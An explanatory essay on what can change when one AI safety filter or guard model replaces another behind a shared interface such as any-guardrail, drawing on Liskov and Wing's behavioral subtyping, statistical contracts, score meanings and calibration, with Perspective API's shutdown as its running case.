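# What a shared interface does not guarantee when one AI safety filter replaces another

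## What safety filters do and why they get replaced

A safety filter reads text or images and returns a verdict on whether they are harmful. Operators of chat assistants, forums and comment sections use filters because far more material passes through their systems than people could read. A moderation endpoint is a filter that a company runs on its own servers and that other programs call over the internet. A guard model is a machine-learning model for this one task, which an operator can often download and run. "Guardrail" is a looser word for either, and sometimes for the whole system of rules around an AI product. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm ran in partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, describes the job as deciding whether a piece of content is safe and, if it isn't, which policy it breaks.

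Many filters now take the same input and return the same fields, so an operator can replace one with another by editing one line of code. The application may not behave as it did before, however.

### Before the model, after it, or on users' posts

A safety filter can check the input or output of an AI product's main model, which is usually a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chat assistants. An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. It screens for threats such as jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules), prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will process) and attempts to extract personal data. Blocking a prompt at this stage also saves the cost of running the main model, as Artificial Analysis points out. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it, so it can catch harmful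 answers to prompts that looked innocent. Some filters score the prompt and the answer in one call.

Other filters check what people write to each other rather than text going to or from an LLM. The forum software Discourse has a plugin that sends members' posts to Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 for how toxic a comment is likely to seem. If the score is above one threshold, which Discourse suggests setting at about 0.85, the software asks the author to confirm before the post goes up. After the post is up, a score above a second threshold flags it for the moderators. Discourse expects a setting above 0.9 to flag only highly toxic posts.

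### From a score to an action

The filter returns a score, and the application's own code acts on it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, returns a yes-or-no flag and scores for 13 categories of harm. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Under such a policy, the application might hide the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account that submitted it.

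Suppose a simple application sends every message to a filter and blocks any that score above 0.7. The *score* is the number the filter gives the message, and 0.7 is the *threshold* above which the application acts. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They describe researchers turning its scores into yes-or-no labels at ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold they chose.

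Suppose an application receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and blocks any that the filter scores above 0.7. The filter scores 80 of the harmful messages and 45 of the 900 harmless ones above that threshold. Its *recall*, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 80%, and its *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 5%. Because harmless messages are much more common, they still make up 45 of the 125 blocked messages, more than a third. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the application might catch 90 of the harmful messages and block 108 harmless ones, for a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 12%. Which setting is better depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a clinical tool favor recall and that a consumer chat service favor leaving safe content alone.

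These percentages depend on which 100 messages are counted as harmful. That is determined by the *harm definition*, which consists of the categories a filter looks for and the rules for what falls under each. OpenAI's definition counts hateful content about chess players as harassment, not hate, because its hate category covers only groups such as those of race, religion or disability. Another company could draw that line elsewhere, or leave out insults to chess players altogether, which would change the number of harmful messages among the same 1,000.

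A threshold is also specific to the model it was chosen for. Discourse's plugin lets a forum choose between two Perspective models, "standard" and "severe toxicity", which both return a score between 0 and 1 through the same service. Discourse recommends a threshold of 0.9 for the standard model, to limit false flags, and calls 0.7 reasonable for the severe one. At the default settings, the standard model flags an affectionate message containing a swear word, but the severe model doesn't. A forum that switched to the severe model and kept the threshold at 0.9 would flag fewer messages than Discourse's advice intends, even though its settings would appear correct.

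### One result type for some forty filters

An *interface* is the agreed form of a component's inputs and outputs, such as the names and types of the fields. any-guardrail, an open-source Python library from Mozilla.ai (the AI company of the Mozilla group, best known for the Firefox browser), puts a common interface in front of filters that otherwise have little in common. Its catalog, *Guardrails*, lists some forty, among them hosted moderation services, prompt-injection detectors and safety classifiers for Polish and Korean. Whichever one a programmer picks, the result has the form that Mozilla.ai sets out on the reference page *Types*. The main fields are:

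- `valid`: true if the content passed, false if it did not.
- `score`: a number for the risk, where higher means riskier. It can be empty.
- `categories`: a list of harm categories, each with a name and, where available, its own score, severity level and a mark for whether it was the trigger.
- `action`: a piece of text for the provider's own verdict. It can be empty too.

Other fields can hold an explanation, the position of the offending passage and the provider's raw response. Mozilla.ai writes that application code "can swap guardrails without changes" because every filter in the library shares this result type. The sample program on PyPI, the public catalog of Python packages, creates a filter by name, passes it the user's prompt, and calls the LLM only if `valid` is true. A programmer can replace the filter by editing that name.

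Mozilla.ai argues for a shared interface in *Introducing any-guardrail* because most guard models have their own steps for preparing the text, running the model and reading the result, which makes it hard to test which one suits a given use. Its product page, *One interface for keeping AI agents safe*, adds that prompts and category labels also differ. Artificial Analysis ran into this problem when it compared models on 7,232 prompts. Some returned structured data, some the words "harmful" or "unharmful" and some a yes or no, so the firm had to convert all the results to safe or unsafe before comparing them. It also had to write a safety policy for each kind of model that takes one from the user. A shared library can do much of the conversion of results once for everybody.

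A common interface can also reduce dependence on one vendor. Mozilla's manifesto *Owners, not renters* opposes AI that people rent from a few closed platforms, whose owners can change the terms at any time. It calls for open developer interfaces, including for guardrails, that "don't lock you into a single vendor". Such an interface also lets operators sooner replace a filter that works badly. Mozilla.ai reports that one of the biggest complaints about guard models is poor performance in a company's own setting, either because the category list doesn't fit or because the real traffic is unlike the training data. The operator can then look for a better filter, and Mozilla.ai's *A Unified Foundation for AI Applications* promises that the swap itself happens "instantly".

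All of this supports testing filters side by side more strongly than it supports swapping them in a running service. Someone examines the results of a trial, whereas a running service keeps its old threshold and review queue after the swap. The theory of substitution in software also requires more of a replacement than a matching interface. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two test results as comparable only if they share the dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software, and the library's own tables never compare results that differ in any of these. The interface enforces no similar rule on a live `score`, so a program can apply the same threshold of 0.7 to scores from two unrelated models.

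### A service closes, a model changes, an operator moves

Perspective is a large service that is now closing. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw launched it in 2017, it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it wants to turn to other challenges. It offers no direct migration support and says only that various tools inspired by Perspective are available.

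Vendors now offer replacements for Perspective API. Vettly's *Migrate from Perspective API* advertises a "drop-in replacement with the same toxicity categories". ExtraLenses' *The self-hosted Perspective API replacement* promises the same request and response format, so that an operator can change a web address and leave the moderation logic alone. The same page also advertises fewer false alarms because its filter tags individual sentences instead of whole comments, so a buyer should expect verdicts to change even though the format stays the same.

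Perspective will return no scores from January 2027, so an operator who wants to check such a promise by comparing the old and new filters' scores for the same messages must collect the old scores before then. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets, partly to give successors a fixed baseline. However, these snippets are unlikely to include a forum's own posts.

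A swap can also happen without the operator deciding on it. Developers usually call OpenAI's endpoint under the name `omni-moderation-latest`, and OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind it. OpenAI warns that policies which rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". It has already replaced the model once, when *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a new classifier in the existing service, with additional harm categories and newly calibrated scores. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without letting users stay on an earlier version. any-guardrail uses the "latest" name by default, although a programmer can pin a dated version, as Mozilla.ai shows in *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage*. Pinning looks workable for now, since the dated version goes back to September 2024 and OpenAI was still issuing documentation for it in June 2026,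 in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

Sometimes the operator prefers another provider. On the support page for the Perspective plugin, one respondent recommended an LLM-based triage feature that Discourse's customers already use, saying it adapts better to each community. Another user later posted the closure notice and asked about general LLMs, and got the same recommendation. One forum owner objected that the LLM they had tried, Gemini Flash 2.0, was no longer good enough for their community, and was advised to try a newer version. Operators also switch to reduce cost and delay, since a filter adds some of both to every request it screens. An operator who chooses to switch at least knows about the change in advance and can test beforehand.

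### What can change unseen

If the application that blocks whatever scores above 0.7 runs on any-guardrail, the operator can change the filter's name and the program will still run. The rule's effect then depends on what the new filter puts into `score`. Mozilla.ai documents what each filter puts there, for instance on the pages *OpenAI Moderation*, *Azure Content Safety* (a Microsoft service), *Bedrock Guardrails* (an Amazon service) and *WildGuard* (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI). The last column of the table is based on these descriptions.

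| Filter | What `score` holds | Effect of "block above 0.7" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | The highest of 13 category probabilities | Blocks if any category exceeds 0.7 |
| Azure Content Safety | By default, the highest severity on a scale of 0 to 7, divided by 7 | Blocks from severity 5 upward (5/7 ≈ 0.71) and passes severity 4 (≈ 0.57) |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 1.0 if the operator's Amazon policy intervened, otherwise 0.0 | Blocks every intervention; a threshold of 0.2 or 0.9 would do the same |
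| WildGuard | Nothing | The comparison has no number to work with |

The differences are documented, and the page *Taxonomy* lists which forms of output leave the score empty. But a running program receives the same number for a severity of 5 out of 7 as for a probability of 71%. An application can avoid this problem by reading only `valid`, as the sample program does, but its operator then relies on a threshold that somebody else chose. By default, `valid` turns false above a probability of 0.5 with OpenAI's filter and at severity 2 or higher with Microsoft's.

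A replacement filter can define a category of harm differently under the same label, or lack the category entirely. Vettly promises that the OpenAI classifier it offers covers all of Perspective's categories, and its mapping table includes profanity, but none of OpenAI's 13 categories is for profanity. A swear word may well raise the harassment score when it comes with an insult. But a children's forum that bans all swearing could use Perspective's profanity score, and would need to check whether the replacement still provides one. Vettly's table also maps Perspective's separate scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and insults to a single harassment category, with advice to use a lower threshold for severe toxicity.

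Filters also differ in what happens when they produce no usable answer. An application *fails closed* if it blocks the content and *fails open* if it lets the content through. any-guardrail's version of WildGuard fails closed. If the software cannot read the model's verdict, it sets `valid` to false and records the failure in a separate field, so a program that checks only `valid` will treat a harmless message as harmful. OpenAI's combined service returns an LLM's answer and its moderation scores together, but an error message can arrive in place of the scores. OpenAI's sample code checks for this error and stops. A program that skipped the check and treated a missing flag as "not flagged" would show the user the unscreened answer. Watching an application while its filter works normally won't show whether it fails open or closed.

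## What it means for one component to stand in for another

In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists developed *behavioral subtyping*, the principle that a replacement for part of a program must keep every property that users of the original were entitled to rely on. An interface covers only some of these properties. The rest belong to the *contract*, which specifies how a component must behave beyond the form of its inputs and outputs.

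### Stacks, queues and bags

The standard example compares two ways of storing items, a stack and a queue. Both can have an operation called `put`, which adds an item, and one called `get`, which removes an item and returns it. In a stack, `get` removes the newest item, while in a queue it removes the oldest. After a program puts in 1, 2 and 3, `get` returns 3 from a stack and 1 from a queue. A check of names and types would accept either in place of the other. But if a word processor keeps edits in a stack so that "undo" reverses the latest one, replacing the stack with a queue would make "undo" reverse the oldest edit.

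In the keynote *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy*, Liskov (1987) used stacks and queues to argue that matching names and types are "not enough". She proposed a stronger test, under which type S is a subtype of type T if each object of S can replace some object of T in every program written for T without changing the program's behavior. Taken literally, this test would rule out almost every new filter, because operators usually switch filters to change some decisions.

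*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) states a *subtype requirement*: if one can prove a property φ(x) for every object x of type T, then φ(y) must hold for every object y of type S, where S is a subtype of T. What one can prove about T depends on its specification, the written description of what it does. The replacement may therefore differ from the original wherever the specification leaves something open.

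Liskov and Wing illustrate this with a third type, the bag. Its `get` operation removes an item, but the specification leaves open which one. Either a stack or a queue can stand in for a bag, because a program written to the bag's specification cannot rely on a particular order.

The result type that any-guardrail's filters share resembles a bag because it guarantees so little about the `score`. About forty very different filters can all meet such a loose description, and a program that relied only on that description would work with any of them. The rule "block above 0.7" treats the bag as a stack, because it also needs a number to be present and 0.7 to mark a suitable level of risk, and the result type guarantees neither.

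Type checking cannot catch a difference in meaning between two scores of the same type. Simas (2026), in *Semantic Completeness for Correct Maintenance*, proves more generally that a test based only on structure gives the right answer exactly when all items with the same structure need the same handling. Otherwise, the data must carry an extra label, which for a score could be the name of the filter that produced it.

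### The rules, applied to a filter

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, explains the core rules of design by contract by comparing them to a business contract. In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992), a client in Paris hires a courier. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 meters, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. The courier owes the client nothing if the package weighs 6 kilograms, but can't add new conditions if the package meets the listed ones. In software, the caller's obligation is called the *precondition*, and what the component guarantees in return is called the *postcondition*.

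Now suppose the courier passes the job to a subcontractor the client has never heard of. The subcontractor could let the client down by refusing packages over 4 kilograms or by taking six hours. Accepting 8 kilograms and delivering in three hours would be fine. Toth summarizes this in *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions*: a subtype "must require no more and promise no less".

Liskov and Wing's definition contains both rules and adds others for errors, invariants (facts that always hold) and change over time. In the table, the arrow means "implies", so the first condition means that any input that meets the old filter's requirements also meets the new one's.

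| Subject of the rule | Condition | What a replacement filter must do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | precondition(old) ⇒ precondition(new) | Accept every language, length and medium that the old filter accepted |
| Outputs | postcondition(new) ⇒ postcondition(old) | Give scores and verdicts that mean what the old ones meant and are at least as reliable |
| Errors | errors(new) ⊆ errors(old) | Raise no kind of error that the old filter could not raise |
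| Invariants | invariant(new) ⇒ invariant(old) | Keep whatever was true of every result, such as a score between 0 and 1 |
| Change over time | constraint(new) ⇒ constraint(old) | Never change in a way that the old contract ruled out |

The input rule applies to length limits. Liskov and Wing compare a large bag, which holds up to 2³² items, with a small one that holds 20. The small bag can't replace the large one, because a program using the large bag is allowed to add a 21st item. Likewise, a filter that reads at most 2,000 characters can't replace one that reads up to 10,000.

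The reverse swap isn't always harmless. Liskov and Wing point out that 64-bit integers can't stand in for 32-bit ones, because a program may expect the error that occurs when a number grows too large for 32 bits. A forum might similarly use its filter's "too long" error to keep out enormous posts. A replacement without a length limit breaks the old filter's contract if the contract promised that error, but is free to accept longer posts if the contract didn't cover them.

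Toth also describes a relaxed output rule, which requires the old guarantees to hold only for inputs that the old contract covered. This version seems right for filters. Suppose the old filter handled English and German, and the new one adds Polish but handles it badly. The old contract did not cover Polish, so the new filter can still be a valid replacement.

When the two components store or report values differently, Liskov and Wing require a translation, which they call an abstraction function. The translation from a stack to a bag, for example, discards the order of the items. The rules must then hold for the translated values. Similarly, any-guardrail translates Microsoft's severity levels by dividing them by 7. The result lies between 0 and 1, so it satisfies the invariant. But it isn't a probability, so it fails an output clause that requires one. Finding a translation that preserves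 the meaning of a score is a separate problem.

Meyer takes a cautionary example of error handling from a programming textbook. Given a negative number, a square-root routine prints a message and returns to its caller without signaling an error, so the caller continues as if it had a square root. Similarly, if a filter returned a score of 0 whenever its model was down, the application would let messages through unchecked and have no error to log. If the new filter can return an error that the old one never could, such as "rate limit exceeded", the application has no code for that case and may also let the message through.

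### A contract for the running example

The operator might write the contract below for the application that blocks every message scoring above 0.7. The recall and false alarm rate come from the earlier example of 1,000 messages, and the other figures are invented.

- Inputs: text messages in English or German, up to 10,000 characters.
- Score: an estimate of the probability that the message is harmful under the operator's own harm definition.
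- Verdict: at a threshold of 0.7, the filter flags at least 80% of harmful messages and at most 5% of harmless ones.
- Errors: within two seconds, the filter returns either a score or one of two errors, "unavailable" and "input not supported". The application sends the message to a human reviewer in both cases.
- Invariants: every score lies between 0 and 1, and every result names the filter and its version.
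- Stability: the same message gets the same score until the operator chooses a new version.

The two-second limit goes beyond what Liskov and Wing cover. They deal only with properties of the form "nothing bad happens", not those of the form "something good eventually happens", such as a guarantee that an answer will arrive. An application that holds each message until it has a verdict needs that guarantee.

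On every call, the application can check the clauses that cover the score's range, the version, the kind of error and the time taken. It can't check the verdict clause this way, because a filter with 80% recall misses one harmful message in five, so a single missed threat doesn't show a breach. To check this clause, the operator needs a sample of messages that people have labeled as harmful or harmless.

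It also matters that the operator, not the old filter's vendor, wrote this contract. Liskov and Wing handle their integers by defining a general integer type that leaves the size open. Neither the 32-bit nor the 64-bit type can replace the other, but both are subtypes of the general one, and a program written for the general type can use either. The operator's contract can serve as the general type, so the new filter doesn't have to reproduce everything the old one did, as long as both meet the contract. For example, if an application never uses image scores, the contract doesn't need to require them.

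### Better filters that break the contract

Suppose the new filter is stricter. It flags all 125 messages that the old one flagged and 73 more, of which 10 are harmful and 63 harmless. Its recall rises from 80% to 90%, so it still meets the promised recall. But it flags 108 of the 900 harmless messages, a false alarm rate of 12%, which is above the 5% the contract allows.

The output rule allows a replacement to make a stronger promise, which in the theory means one that rules out more behavior. For example, "at least 90% recall and at most 4% false alarms" is stronger than the operator's contract. A stricter filter doesn't necessarily make a stronger promise in this sense, because "flags whatever the old filter flagged, and possibly more" puts no limit on false alarms.

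*Program Promises* (2008) defines substitution as a relation between sets of promises, where one set can stand in for another only if a component can keep both at once. For example, a square is a rectangle in mathematics, but it can't replace one in a program that sets width and height separately. Likewise, the stricter filter does well on the recall clause, which people tend to think of first, but fails the false alarm clause. The contract needs both, because a program that blocks every message would satisfy the recall clause, and a program that blocks nothing would satisfy the false alarm clause.

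The operator of a children's forum might still prefer the stricter filter. If so, the operator has reason to rewrite the contract and warn the moderators, who may face complaints about 63 more wrongly blocked messages per thousand.

A more accurate filter can still fail on the input rule. For example, it might reach 95% recall with 2% false alarms, but only in English. In Meyer's terms, this is a subcontractor who delivers faster but refuses half the packages. A real filter might not refuse a German message at all, and may instead return a number that looks like any other, even though its vendor guarantees nothing about it.

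Meyer advises assigning each check to one side, so the contract should state whether the application tests the language before the call or the filter returns "input not supported". The operator could also send German messages to a second filter and treat the two filters, together with the code that chooses between them, as a single component, which might well meet the contract. If all the users write in English, the operator can remove German from the contract.

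A new filter may agree with the old one on every test item today but behave differently after its vendor retrains it next month. Liskov and Wing's rule on change over time, which they regarded as their main addition to earlier work, applies to this case. They compare a bag whose capacity never changes with a "dynamic" bag that has an extra operation, `change_bound`, for altering the capacity. A program written for ordinary bags never calls `change_bound`, but if it shares a dynamic bag with another user who does, it will find that the capacity has changed.

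A hosted filter is shared in just this way. Only the vendor can retrain it, and retraining affects every customer. The operator's tests, however many there are, show only how the filter behaved on the day of testing. They can support the verdict clause but not the stability clause, which requires a commitment from the vendor or a copy of the model that the operator controls.

Liskov and Wing define a "varying bag" to cover both fixed and dynamic bags. Its capacity may or may not change, so its users can't deduce anything about its future capacity. A filter that a developer calls under the name "latest" has a similar contract, because its scores may or may not change. An application that tolerates this can also use a pinned version, but an application that depends on stable scores can't safely move from a pinned version to "latest".

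### If the filter has no specification

The main objection to applying this theory to filters is that a learned classifier has no specification for a replacement to preserve. Developers train filters on labeled examples because nobody can write down a rule that separates harmful messages from harmless ones. Without a specification, the subtype requirement is either too weak or too strict to be useful. If nothing can be proved about the old filter, any filter may replace it, and if all of the old filter's behavior counts as its specification, including its mistakes, only an exact copy may replace it.

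I think the objection is right about individual verdicts and wrong about contracts.

 A contract doesn't have to say what the filter will do with each message. It can limit how often the filter goes wrong. For each class *k* of input, such as a language or a category of harm, it sets a floor on recall and a ceiling on false alarms:

recall in class *k* ≥ *r*ₖ, and false alarm rate in class *k* ≤ *a*ₖ

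This is a *statistical contract*, and the output rule applies to it. A replacement qualifies if its guaranteed minimums are no lower than the original's and its guaranteed maximums are no higher. For example, a filter that guarantees a recall of at least 85% also meets a guarantee of at least 80%.

The classes matter because an average can hide a collapse. Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful messages are in English and 20 in German:

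| | English (80 harmful) | German (20 harmful) | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter catches | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80% |
| New filter catches | 78 (97.5%) | 4 (20%) | 82% |

The new filter misses four out of five harmful messages in German, so it fails a contract with a floor for each language, but it passes one with a single floor of 80%.

Such a contract is weaker than a proof. Liskov prefers mathematical proof where the specification is precise enough, and calls testing a "somewhat unsatisfactory technique". A proof about stacks covers every sequence of `put` and `get`, whereas a measured recall holds only for messages like the ones in the sample. Users who adopt new slang will send different messages, and so will attackers who search for wordings that the filter misses.

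The measurement is also uncertain. If a filter catches 16 of 20 harmful German messages, its true recall on such messages could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. Finer classes make the contract more informative, but each class needs enough labeled messages of its own.

Individual users get no guarantee either. Two filters with 80% recall and 5% false alarms on the same 1,000 messages could still disagree on as many as 130 of them if they made entirely different mistakes. Yang (2026) cites a result by Leavens and Naumann that behavioral subtyping is necessary and sufficient for a form of reasoning in which programmers rely only on the original's specification. With a statistical contract, an operator can still reason this way, but only about rates. The operator can expect the filter to block few harmless messages, though it might block any particular one.

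The loss is smaller when measured against everyday practice. Liskov and Wing expected programmers to apply their rules mostly informally, and much ordinary software is put into use on the basis of tests. The statistical contract would also reject both the stricter filter and the one that fails in German, which a check of the interface alone would accept.

*Investigating the Impact of SOLID Design Principles on Machine Learning Code Understanding* (2024) describes an experiment that applied Liskov's principle to machine-learning code to study how people read it. Participants found the code easier to understand when it was restructured to follow this principle and a related one on dependencies. The results also favored the restructured code on questions about whether a model could be replaced without changing the code that calls it. any-guardrail offers the same benefit, but this leaves open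 whether the new model's predictions are fit for the same use.

A closer parallel comes from quantum computing, where noisy hardware makes exact agreement unrealistic. *QCIVET* (Yeniaras and Karimov, 2026) turns Liskov and Wing's rules into a test that runs alongside the program. The test measures the output of a quantum stage and accepts the stage if the result lies within a calibrated tolerance of its contract. The paper also describes "sneaky" replacements, which look correct in one kind of measurement and misbehave in others. They pass a contract that specifies only that one kind but fail a contract that specifies several. The ideal calculation predicted a signature of 1.401 for a sneaky replacement, and the result was 1.386 in simulation and 1.420 on a real IBM processor.

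A contract that measures only recall has the same weakness as one with a single quantum measurement. Yeniaras and Karimov prove that if a replacement comes close to the original on every measurement in a complete set, its overall behavior must also be close to the original's. For a single quantum bit, a small standard set is enough. No short list of message classes could give the same guarantee for a filter, because its inputs include anything people might write. A new filter could meet every floor and ceiling in the contract and still block song lyrics if the contract had no class for lyrics.

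## What a score means

The contract in the running example defines the score as an estimate of the probability that a message is harmful, but few filters are guaranteed to return exactly that. A number between 0 and 1 can stand for at least five different things, so the rule "block above 0.7" may change meaning when one filter replaces another.

### Five readings of 0.7

| What the score expresses | What 0.7 means |
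|---|---|
| A ranking | The message is riskier than one that scores 0.6 |
| The model's confidence | The model gives the answer "unsafe" 70% of the weight |
| The probability of a violation | Of all messages with this score, 70% break the policy |
| Severity | The harm is fairly serious, on a scale from none to extreme |
| The share of people who would object | Seven readers in ten would find the message offensive |

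The weakest meaning a score can have is a rank order. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* that the scores of abuse classifiers usually rank messages, but the gaps between scores have no fixed meaning. A message that scores 0.8 is more likely to be abusive than one that scores 0.4, but not necessarily twice as likely. An operator can still choose a threshold by looking at examples, but that threshold applies only to that filter.

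Confidence scores come from the way language models produce text. A guard model built on an LLM gives every word it could write next a number, the logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits *z* of the two possible answers into a score:

score = exp(*z*_unsafe) / (exp(*z*_unsafe) + exp(*z*_safe))

The scores for "unsafe" and "safe" add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula does not adjust them to match how often the model is right. They also depend on how the question is worded. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that read both images and text the same safety question in 15 wordings. Across wordings, the standard deviation of the score for the same input averaged 0.16 to 0.30, enough to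 move many scores across a threshold.

One model can produce two confidence scores. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) computed one score from each model's logits and prompted the model to state another on a scale of 1 to 10. The stated score was closer to the model's accuracy for every model in that comparison.

Severity differs from probability. A mild insult may have a probability near 1 of breaking a policy on insults, but a low severity. An ambiguous remark about a bomb may have a low probability and a high severity. *FlexGuard* (Ding, 2026) presents a guard model whose score reflects severity, and operators choose a threshold to match how strict they want to be. If such a model replaced a probability filter and the threshold stayed at 0.7, the application would probably start to let mild insults through.

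The moderation vendor Sightengine's image score reflects the model's confidence, while its text score reflects how likely someone is to find the text problematic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's score does not correspond to how prevalent the harm is, how severe it is or how much the people who labeled the data agreed.

### Which end is risky

A safe message can also score low on one measure and high on another. Hu records both the probability that a model assigns to "flag" and its confidence in whichever verdict it returns. A friendly greeting might get a flag probability of 0.03 and a confidence of 0.97. An application that treated confidence as a risk score would block the messages with the lowest flag probabilities.

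any-guardrail prevents this mistake by making higher mean riskier for every filter. The rule also covers *judges*, which are LLMs that rate a text against written criteria, for example from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. On such a scale the highest rating often means the best answer. *Taxonomy* explains that the library converts these ratings to a "canonical risk axis". If 10 means fully acceptable, a simple conversion of a rating *r* would be:

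risk = (10 − *r*) / 9

Converting a ten-point safety rating to a risk score between 0 and 1 turns a 9 into 0.11 and a 2 into 0.89. The scores then have the same direction and range as other risk scores. But the conversion treats every step as equal, although the criteria may put a wide gap between a 3 and a 4 and hardly any between a 9 and a 10. The same threshold also falls in different places on different scales. After this kind of conversion, "block above 0.7" blocks ratings of 1 and 2 on a five-point scale and ratings of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale. Whether a 3 out of 10 is about as bad as a 2 out of 5 depends on the criteria.

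A converted rating is not a probability, and neither is Microsoft's severity level divided by 7, because rescaling alone can't calibrate a value. *Taxonomy* nevertheless describes filters without a score as lacking "a calibrated risk value", which suggests that the others have one.

A score of 0 can mean that the model did not assess the input for that category. According to OpenAI's guide, its endpoint returns 0 for categories that support only text, such as harassment, when an application sends an image without text. An insulting caption inside a picture can therefore get a harassment score of 0. A program can tell whether a category was assessed and scored 0 or not assessed at all by reading another field in the result, which lists the types of input that each score covers.

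### How to measure calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it agrees with frequencies. Of the messages that score 0.7, 70% are harmful, and the same holds at every other value *s*:

P(harmful | score = *s*) = *s*

A single message can't confirm or refute this, because it is either harmful or not. Testers therefore sort a labeled sample into bins by score. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of messages that are harmful. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of messages *n* in each bin *b* out of a total of *N*:

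ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |share harmful in *b* − average score in *b*|

Suppose a filter scores 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and the tester uses two bins:

| Bin | Messages | Average score | Harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 800 | 0.10 | 40 (5%) | 0.05 |
| High scores | 200 | 0.80 | 60 (30%) | 0.50 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14. Among the high scores, where the threshold lies, the gap is 0.50, much larger than this average.

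Weng and colleagues use this version of the measure. Hu uses another, as do Liu and colleagues, which compares the model's confidence in its verdicts with the share of verdicts that are right. That version puts confident "safe" and confident "unsafe" verdicts in the same bin, so overconfidence in one kind can cancel underconfidence in the other. If a filter gives equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, all with 90% confidence, and 100% of the "safe" verdicts and 80% of the "unsafe" ones are right, the measured error is zero.

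In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models on 12 public benchmarks. None averaged below 10%, the level above which they consider calibration poor. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model) on users' prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on models' answers. Most of the models were overconfident, giving a majority of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another, so a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of calibration on another. These models have since had successors. The study also excluded hosted services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

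Newer results show that a low ECE doesn't make a good filter. Hu tested models on seven benchmarks with about 200 items each, roughly half of them harmful. An operator choosing by ECE alone from the five models in the main ranking would have picked OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any of the others. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, 0.368, and flagged 85% of the harmless items. Because it flagged nearly everything, its calibration error was only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones.

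### The share of harmful items behind a score

Calibrating a score fits it to a particular mix of messages. Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and few comment sections contain that much toxicity.

The effect is easiest to calculate with *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Let *s* be a score that is calibrated on a set with a harmful share π₀, and let π be the harmful share in the operator's own traffic. The probability *p* that a message with this score is harmful in that traffic then follows from Bayes' rule:

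*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

For a score of 0.7 from a half-toxic set, in traffic where 1% of messages are harmful, the steps are:

1. The odds for the score are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33.
2. The odds in the half-toxic set are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so dividing by them changes nothing.
3. The odds in the real traffic are 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101.
4. The product is 2.33 × 0.0101 = 0.0236.
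5. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.0236 / 1.0236, or about 2.3%.

Counting messages gives the same answer. On the half-toxic set, a score of about 0.7 is 7/3 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. Suppose it occurs in 7 of every 1,000 harmful messages and 3 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Then among 100,000 real messages, 1,000 of them harmful, 7 harmful and 297 harmless messages will have that score. Only 2.3% of the messages with that score (7 of 304) are therefore harmful.

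The formula assumes that only the share of harmful messages changes, but in real traffic the harmful and harmless messages themselves can also differ. Vidgen and colleagues had five people label 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election and found that a Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of toxicity of only about 0.2. The formula would give that result if about 10% of the tweets were toxic. But the number of tweets each annotator labeled toxic ranged from 12 to 103, so the gap probably reflects different standards for toxicity as well as a different share of toxic tweets.

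A threshold on Perspective's score can still be useful. Coral Project, which makes comment software for publishers, offers a plugin that by default rejects comments scoring above 0.8. Where 1% of comments are toxic, the formula would give a comment scoring exactly 0.8 just a 4% or so probability of being toxic, but the cutoff only needs to separate toxic comments from the rest well enough. Vidgen and colleagues understood Jigsaw's normalization as a way to keep 0.8 a useful cutoff when Jigsaw updated the model. A fixed reference set can do that even if its mix of toxic and non-toxic comments is unrealistic.

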